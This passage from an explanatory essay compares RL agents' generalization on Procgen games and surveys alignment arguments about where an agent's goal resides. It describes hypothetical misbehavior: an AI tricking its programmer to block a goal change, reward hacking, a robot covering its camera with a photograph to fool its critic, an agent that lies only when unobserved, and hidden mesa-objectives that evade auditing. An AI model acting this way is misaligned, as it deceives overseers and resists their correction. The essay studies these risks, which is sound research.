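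Such a comparison is a fair test of complete agents, because each plays the policy it learned. But one agent varies its moves and the other hardly ever does, and this difference can affect scores more than the learned values do. In Miner, EDE scored 0.7 on new levels, close to the 0.60 that Keshari's PPO agents earned when they always took their most probable action, and both scores are below random play. In Heist, EDE's 1.5 is also below the random player's 3.15. The two studies used different test programs and amounts of training, so the similarity is only a hint that EDE scores poorly because it gets stuck. Getting stuck would also have to explain why EDE failed on its training levels in Miner.

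An experimenter could easily test this idea by sampling a trained Q-network's actions from a softmax over its Q-values and playing the same new levels. A large gain in Miner would mean that the Q-values contain useful information that the argmax discards. If the score stayed near the random player's, the Q-values themselves would be the problem.

PPO's lead over EDE on new Heist levels also means little, because neither agent clearly beats random play. Jiang and colleagues' table gives PPO 2.5 on new levels, below Keshari's figure for random play. In Keshari's longer runs, PPO scored 6.94 on the Heist levels it had trained on, where random play scored 3.54, but only 3.00 on new levels, where random play scored 3.15. PPO had learned its training levels, but that learning did not measurably carry over to new ones.

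### Errors that an actor can leave behind

Games that both kinds of agent can learn make the comparison cleaner. In Jiang and colleagues' tables, EDE and DAAC have average returns within 10% of each other on the training levels of five games. Any large difference on new levels of those games should come from how well the agents generalize.

| Game | EDE, training levels | EDE, new levels | DAAC, training levels | DAAC, new levels |
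|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climber | 10.0 | 5.7 | 10.0 | 7.8 |
| Jumper | 9.0 | 5.7 | 8.6 | 6.5 |
| Ninja | 9.1 | 6.1 | 8.8 | 6.8 |
| FruitBot | 27.7 | 25.7 | 29.7 | 28.6 |
| BossFight | 10.6 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 9.6 |

EDE's score drops more than DAAC's on new levels in all five games, although the difference in BossFight is negligible. In Climber, where the two have similar scores on the training levels, EDE loses 4.3 points and DAAC loses 2.2. Raileanu and Fergus's argument predicts this pattern. DAAC's critic can memorize which background belongs to a short level without affecting the policy, whereas EDE uses its Q-network to choose actions, so what the network memorizes can affect them.

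The way the agents choose actions may explain part of the difference. DAAC samples its actions, while a greedy agent that gets stuck on unfamiliar screens would lose more points on new levels than on familiar ones. The two methods also differ in how they explore, how they learn from returns and how much tuning they received. A comparison on five games chosen for their similar training scores cannot show how much each of these factors contributes.

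Regardless of how large each cause is, a Q-network that ranks the wrong action first on a new screen can only be corrected by further training, whereas an actor can choose the right action even when its critic is wrong, as DAAC's seems to do in Ninja. The actor can also make its own mistakes, because it may not have learned better features than the critic.

### Skill on new levels and the choice of goal

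All these scores measure competence, meaning how much reward an agent collects on new levels where the rewarded object is in its usual place. They therefore cannot distinguish a CoinRun agent that has learned to go to the coin from one that has learned to run to the right.

The scores matter for planning an experiment on goals, which has to separate wrong goals from weak skills. On CoinRun, EDE, an improved Q-learning agent, earned 6.7 on new levels and 6.6 on its training levels, while PPO earned 8.6 and 9.4. Random play earned 3.28 on Keshari's levels. So even with its improvements, EDE was much less skilled than PPO at a game that researchers would want to use to compare the agents' goals. More training levels might not have helped, since EDE scored no better on the levels it had trained on.

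Better generalization would not make an agent more likely to learn the intended goal. DAAC and IDAAC discourage the policy from relying on level-specific features, such as background color or the number of steps left. The end wall in CoinRun appears in every level, so these methods do not steer the policy toward the coin instead of the wall.

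## Where alignment researchers locate an agent's goal

A CoinRun agent that runs past the coin is skilled at something other than collecting coins, and researchers disagree about which part of such an agent holds its goal. The debate is mainly within AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend. Some researchers look for the goal in the learned value function. Others think it can be inside the policy network, where a value readout might not reveal it. Much of the disagreement arises because they have different kinds of agent in mind, and the intervention test shows which kinds each argument fits.

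### Reward as a training signal

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that reinforcement learning does not usually produce agents that value reward for its own sake. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers reward without the completed task to the completed task without reward. Suppose a trainer presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts trash in a can. When the rewards arrive, the robot's network is processing trash, cans and arm movements, so the updates strengthen those computations. None of the rewarded decisions depended on the button. Turner therefore expects that if the robot later works out what the button does, it will leave the button alone, because pressing it would train the robot to press buttons instead of putting trash away.

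The REINFORCE update fits this account. The reward sets how far the weights move, but the policy doesn't receive it as an input. If we changed the coin's reward from 10 to 0 or 1,000 after training, the corridor agent would still go right with the same probability. The same is true of a PPO agent. *Two notions of a goal* adds that after deployment, an agent with a training cut-off only optimizes its actions, whereas a continual learner such as a human also keeps learning.

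Turner argues that although training favors agents that collect a lot of reward, it need not produce agents that seek reward, because it favors everything that goes along with reward equally strongly. If the agent is rewarded only at a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then training for reward is also training to reach red objects. The coin and the end wall in CoinRun are ambiguous in the same way.

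In 2023, Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods such as PPO and REINFORCE. The essay describes a contrasting method, value iteration, which passes the value of each state back to the states that lead to it until the values stop changing. Suppose the corridor had a hidden room ten steps from cell 3 with a reward of 1,000. Value iteration would give the route to the room a value of 0.9⁹ × 1,000 = 387, against 9 for the coin, and an agent that acted on these values would go to the room without ever having been there. A policy-gradient agent that had never entered the room would keep going to the coin, and so would a Q-learning agent, because it learns only from the steps it has taken. Turner argues that the guarantees for methods like value iteration mean little in practice, because no real agent can try everything.

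*When is reward ever the optimization target*, an online discussion of Turner's claim, includes a counterexample from policy-gradient learning. REINFORCE trains two networks to choose between a left and a right lever, only one of which usually gives a reward. One network has no input and learns to choose left. If the levers are swapped after training, it keeps choosing left. The other is a recurrent network, which has memory, and receives its past rewards as input. If its training included many swaps, it switches levers after a few failures, even though its weights are frozen.

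To see why the network might wait for a few failures before switching levers, suppose the good lever gives a reward 80% of the time and the bad one 20%. Each failure is then four times as likely on the bad lever as on the good one. If the odds that the levers recently swapped start at 1 to 500, four failures raise them to 256 to 500, and a fifth raises them to 1,024 to 500. A network that had learned to weigh the evidence correctly would switch after the fifth failure.

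Editing the recurrent network's record of past rewards would change its next choice, so reward affects its behavior even though REINFORCE trained it. Turner's argument therefore depends on the policy's inputs and how varied its training was, as well as on the algorithm. But the contributor who gave the example points out that a one-line rule, which switches levers when recent rewards total too little, could replace the network. The example therefore doesn't show that the network values reward for its own sake.

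Turner also says he had not analyzed reinforcement learning that starts from a pretrained language model. Such a model has been trained on text about rewards and AI systems that seek them, so reinforcement learning could strengthen reward-related computations that the robot in his example would not have. His argument is weaker for these models, although that alone does not mean they seek reward.

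### A value function that judges plans

In *The technical alignment problem* (2022, revised 2026), Steven Byrnes discusses a different kind of agent, a future AI system built on the same principles as the brain. One part proposes plans. A learned value function, which he also calls the learned critic, estimates how good each plan is, based on past rewards. A third part, which contains the reward function, can accept this estimate or override it. The agent carries out plans that score well and drops those that score badly.

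Byrnes gives the example of a system that wants to cure cancer and sees its programmer about to change its goal. The plan "let her do it" scores badly because it makes a cure less likely. The plan "trick her" scores well, so the system keeps it and starts working out the details. The value function is constitutive here by the intervention test, because if we lowered the second plan's score far enough, the system would drop it and consider another.

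In this design, what the agent pursues depends on what its value function has learned to score highly. Byrnes therefore divides the alignment problem into outer alignment, where the reward function agrees with the designer's intentions, and inner alignment, where the learned value function agrees with the reward a plan would actually bring. Both can fail. For example, a history of punishments for lying fits a value function that gives lying a low score, but it fits one that gives a low score only to getting caught just as well. The value function is least reliable on new ideas because it scores them by their resemblance to old ones, and a more intelligent agent has more new ideas.

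A value function that predicted reward correctly for every plan would still not solve the problem, because it would give a very high score to a plan for hacking into the reward function and setting the reward to its maximum. If it gave that plan a low score, it would be wrong about the reward and so, by Byrnes's definition, misaligned. He concludes that designers should sometimes prefer the less accurate value function. In the corridor, an inaccurate critic was harmless if it ranked the actions correctly, but here the inaccuracy is desirable because it changes the ranking.

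The argument applies to agents that score their options before acting, such as AlphaZero, MuZero and a robot that picks among sampled actions by Q-value, but not to a deployed PPO agent. Byrnes says this explicitly in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), where he agrees with researchers who expect powerful future AI to have more in common with MuZero than with language models. If powerful systems turn out to be language models that sample from a policy, his account of where the goal is located will not apply to them directly.

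Even in the planning design, the value function does not contain the whole goal. The reward function can override it, and the agent cannot choose a plan that it never generates. The agent's model of the world also affects what it does, as with the MuZero agent whose outdated model led it away from the coin.

### The critic as a place to set goals

If a value function determines what an agent does, designers might be able to read and edit the agent's goals in that function. Seth Herd proposed this in *Human preferences as RL critic values* (2023). He draws on the brain, where he says the basal ganglia act much like an actor and the dopamine system much like a critic. When a light always comes on three seconds before a mouse gets food, the mouse's dopamine response moves from the food to the light. If food follows only half the time, the response to the light is about half as large. Herd suggests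 that human preferences, even for something as abstract as freedom, are value estimates of the same kind. He acknowledges that most of the direct evidence comes from animals and short, simple predictions.

Herd imagines asking an AI system to think about "helping humans get things they want" and then raising the weights that connect the active concepts to the critic. The system would then score plans involving those concepts more highly. He says designers would still have to decide what they want, find the right concepts inside the network and keep the values from shifting later. The edit might also raise the wrong weights. If thinking about helping people also activates a concept of people smiling, the critic would score smiles more highly too.

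The proposal requires, as Herd himself states, that the critic's estimates govern the system's planning and gradually train its habits. His examples of agents with a critic include AlphaZero and OpenAI Five, which plays the video game Dota 2. Editing AlphaZero's value head would change its moves. But OpenAI trained OpenAI Five with PPO, so editing its critic after training would not change how it plays.

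Editing the critic during training could change a PPO agent's behavior, but the change might not last. Suppose a designer raises the critic's estimate for cell 2 of the original corridor from 8.1 to 20. The one-step advantage of going left from cell 3 rises from −1.71 to 0.9 × 20 − 9 = 9, so training pushes the actor toward going left. But the critic keeps learning from the actual return of 8.1. If each update moves its estimate halfway to that return, the estimate falls to 14.05, 11.08 and then 9.59, at which point the advantage of going left is negative again. For the new goal to last, the designer would also have to freeze the critic or change the reward.

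A commenter on Herd's post objected that a person's values are not all in the critic. He wrote that heroin would strongly excite his reward system, but he does not want it. He argued that this preference is stored in his actor, which learned its habits over a lifetime, so a copy of his reward circuitry alone would lack information about his values. Herd agreed that the actor controls much of our behavior and that a habit may run without using the critic. But he added that the critic trained those habits, "so the critic is in charge, minus generalization errors". He also thinks the critic is directly in charge when we plan. For example, a person who imagines life as an addict gets a very bad estimate from the critic and therefore avoids heroin.

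The objection confuses how strongly heroin would excite the reward system, which is a fact about the reward function, with the critic's estimate of future reward, which depends on what it has learned so far. Someone who has never taken heroin may have a critic that gives it a low value, in which case the actor and critic agree. Habits are a better example for the commenter's side. Overwriting the critic does not change a habitual action, just as with a PPO agent, though it can change a planned one. The critic is therefore a reliable guide only to some of the agent's actions, and an observer would have to know which ones.

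Herd's reply also leaves a large exception. Goal misgeneralization is a generalization error, and it can give the actor and critic different proxies, as in the agent that ran through the permeable wall. The critic had helped train that agent's actor, but it did not control what the agent did at the wall.

### A search inside the policy

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, locate the goal in an objective that the trained network may represent internally. They define an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score highly on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but does not search, so it is not an optimizer. Gradient descent is one because it searches for good network weights. A trained network might also be one if it has learned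 to search through plans. They call such a network a mesa-optimizer and its internal objective a mesa-objective. The mesa-objective may differ from the reward, because training only checks that the network's outputs earn reward in the training environment.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" also separates the mesa-objective from the behavioral objective, which is the objective an observer would infer from what the system does. Only a system that searches has a mesa-objective, while even a bottle cap has a trivial behavioral objective.

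Hubinger and colleagues use a simple formula to explain when training might produce a network that searches. They measure optimization in bits, with each bit halving the set of remaining policies. Training supplies P bits in total and has to prepare the network for N different situations that each need their own policy. The network can do x bits of searching itself in each situation, but it costs training f(x) bits to build that ability. The best x is the one that maximizes

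(P − f(x))/N + x

As an illustration, let P = 1,000 and f(x) = 10x²:

| Situations N | Best x | Bits per situation from training | Bits per situation from the network's own search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 49.5 | 1 |
| 100 | 5 | 7.5 | 5 |
| 200 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Training can prepare a good response to each situation when there are few, but when there are many, it is better to build a network that works out the response itself. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions. Their paper is theoretical. They also point out that there is no general and precise definition of an optimizer, which makes it hard to check whether a given network is one. At the time, they did not think any existing system contained a dangerous mesa-optimizer.

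The argument could apply to almost any agent with a large enough network. A table of Q-values cannot search, because it stores separate values for each state. But Hubinger and colleagues think a DQN agent good at chess would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search. They suggest a built-in search, like AlphaZero's, might reduce the need for a learned one.

One of their examples illustrates the intervention test. An agent trains in mazes where all the doors are red, then enters a maze with blue doors and other red objects. Suppose a DQN agent has learned to search for red things. Its Q-values would favor the path to a red object, and the agent would take that path. Overwriting the Q-values would change its path, so they are constitutive, and they agree with its behavior perfectly. But each Q-value is a single number for an action, and one could not tell from these numbers that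 the network computed them by searching for red. If a PPO agent had a similar search inside its policy network, its critic might not reflect the search at all, and overwriting the critic would not stop the search.

Researchers would have to intervene on the network's internal activations to find such a search. A probe that decodes a later move of a winning line from Leela's activations is consistent with some kind of look-ahead but does not show that the network has an objective of its own.

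Byrnes borrowed the term "inner alignment" from Hubinger and colleagues, and he warns that he uses it differently. They use it to mean agreement between the reward and an objective that may be hidden anywhere in the trained network. Byrnes means agreement between the reward and a value function that the programmers deliberately built into the system. Because that function is built in, researchers can read its output directly, which is not guaranteed for an objective hidden in the network.

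### Planners that aim for the critic's approval

A planner that is very good at finding plans its critic scores highly can defeat the critic's purpose. Alignment researchers call this arrangement grader optimization. Suppose a cleaning robot's critic scores plans by the predicted view from its camera. Putting the trash in the can is worth 10, and the critic scores it at 10. Covering the lens with a photograph of a clean room is worth 0, but the critic scores it at 12. A robot that considers only a few ordinary plans will clean the room, but one that considers every possible plan will cover the lens.

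The risk grows with the number of plans the planner considers. If one plan in 1,000 is bad but the critic scores it above all the good ones, a planner that considers ten random plans has a 1% chance of finding such a plan. With 1,000 plans the chance is 63%, and with 5,000 it is over 99%. The robot arms that did worse when a critic chose among 32 actions instead of four may have had a mild form of this problem.

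The critic passes the intervention test here, since lowering the score of the photograph plan would make the robot choose another. But as the planner gets better, a high score becomes weaker evidence that the plan is good. This affects Herd's proposal in particular, because if designers raised the critic's weight on a concept, a strong planner would search for the plans that activate the concept most, which might have little to do with what the designers meant by it.

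One remedy is to have the critic score the room as the robot's world model predicts it, instead of the camera view. The model would predict that the trash is still on the floor, so the photograph plan would score badly. The planner could still exploit errors in the world model, so the remedy only helps if the model is more accurate than the critic was. Before the robot can carry out a plan to rewrite the critic, the current critic has to score it, so the robot would choose the plan only if the current critic already gives a high value to high scores. This is close to Turner's reason for expecting the robot to leave the reward button alone. In Byrnes's dilemma, by contrast, a value function that has learned to predict reward accurately does give such plans a high value.

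The planner may also have an objective of its own, as Hubinger and colleagues fear. Suppose the critic would score three plans at 10, 9.5 and 9, and only the last two serve the planner's objective. If the planner proposes only those two, the critic picks the plan worth 9.5, and the agent's behavior agrees with the readout on every plan the critic has scored. The critic is still constitutive, but it controls only the choice among the plans it receives. To notice anything odd, an observer would have to have the critic score plans that the planner left out, such as the one worth 10.

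An actor trained to maximize a critic, as in DDPG, can exploit the critic's errors in the same way, but correcting the critic after deployment no longer helps.

### Does a critic that drives behavior make an agent easier to audit?

Herd argues that a critic could give researchers a simpler way to interpret a system than studying the complicated representations and habits in the rest of it. This argument is strongest when the critic's scores directly determine what the agent does. If an agent always takes the action with the highest score, it cannot secretly prefer a different next action. An auditor can feed it a situation that has not occurred yet, read the scores and know what it would do.

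However, an auditor could learn the same thing by running a policy network on that situation, since its output also determines the next action or its probability. The scores mainly add information about the actions the agent rejects. The gap between two Q-values shows how large an error in them would reverse the choice. In an agent that plans, the scores can also show which future outcomes the agent rates highly. In Byrnes's example, an auditor who could see the score for tricking the programmer would be warned before the system acted.

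To get that warning, the auditor needs to know which plan the score belongs to. This is easy with AlphaZero, which scores positions on a chess board, but much harder with MuZero, which scores hidden states. Herd accepts that his proposal needs a way to decode the representations that feed the critic. Byrnes thinks interpretability tools are worth seeking because they could connect the designer's intentions directly to the system's goals.

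An agent can also have the wrong goal when the readout is constitutive. In the corridor with the moved coin, the Q-learning agent's scores and actions agree at every step as it walks away from the coin. They would also agree in an agent whose value function scored only getting caught lying as bad, which would tell the truth whenever someone might check and lie when nobody could. An auditor who looked only for disagreement between scores and behavior would find nothing wrong with either agent.

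To find the wrong goal, an auditor has to test situations in which the intended goal and the possible proxies lead to different actions, such as a level with the coin away from the wall or a chance to tell a lie that nobody will discover. The auditor has to think of those situations whether the agent has a constitutive critic or only a policy. A readout of the critic's value estimates makes each test more informative. A score of 9 for walking away from the coin shows that the agent expects reward there and has not simply failed to find its way, which is hard to tell from behavior alone.

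Byrnes cites LeCun's proposed design for autonomous machines as a case where designers could see the problem in advance. In that design, a cost module drives the agent, which searches for actions that keep the cost low, and a trainable critic predicts later outcomes, so an auditor would know exactly where to look for the agent's motives. Byrnes objects that several of the built-in costs, as the proposal describes them, work directly against human control and against concern for other people.
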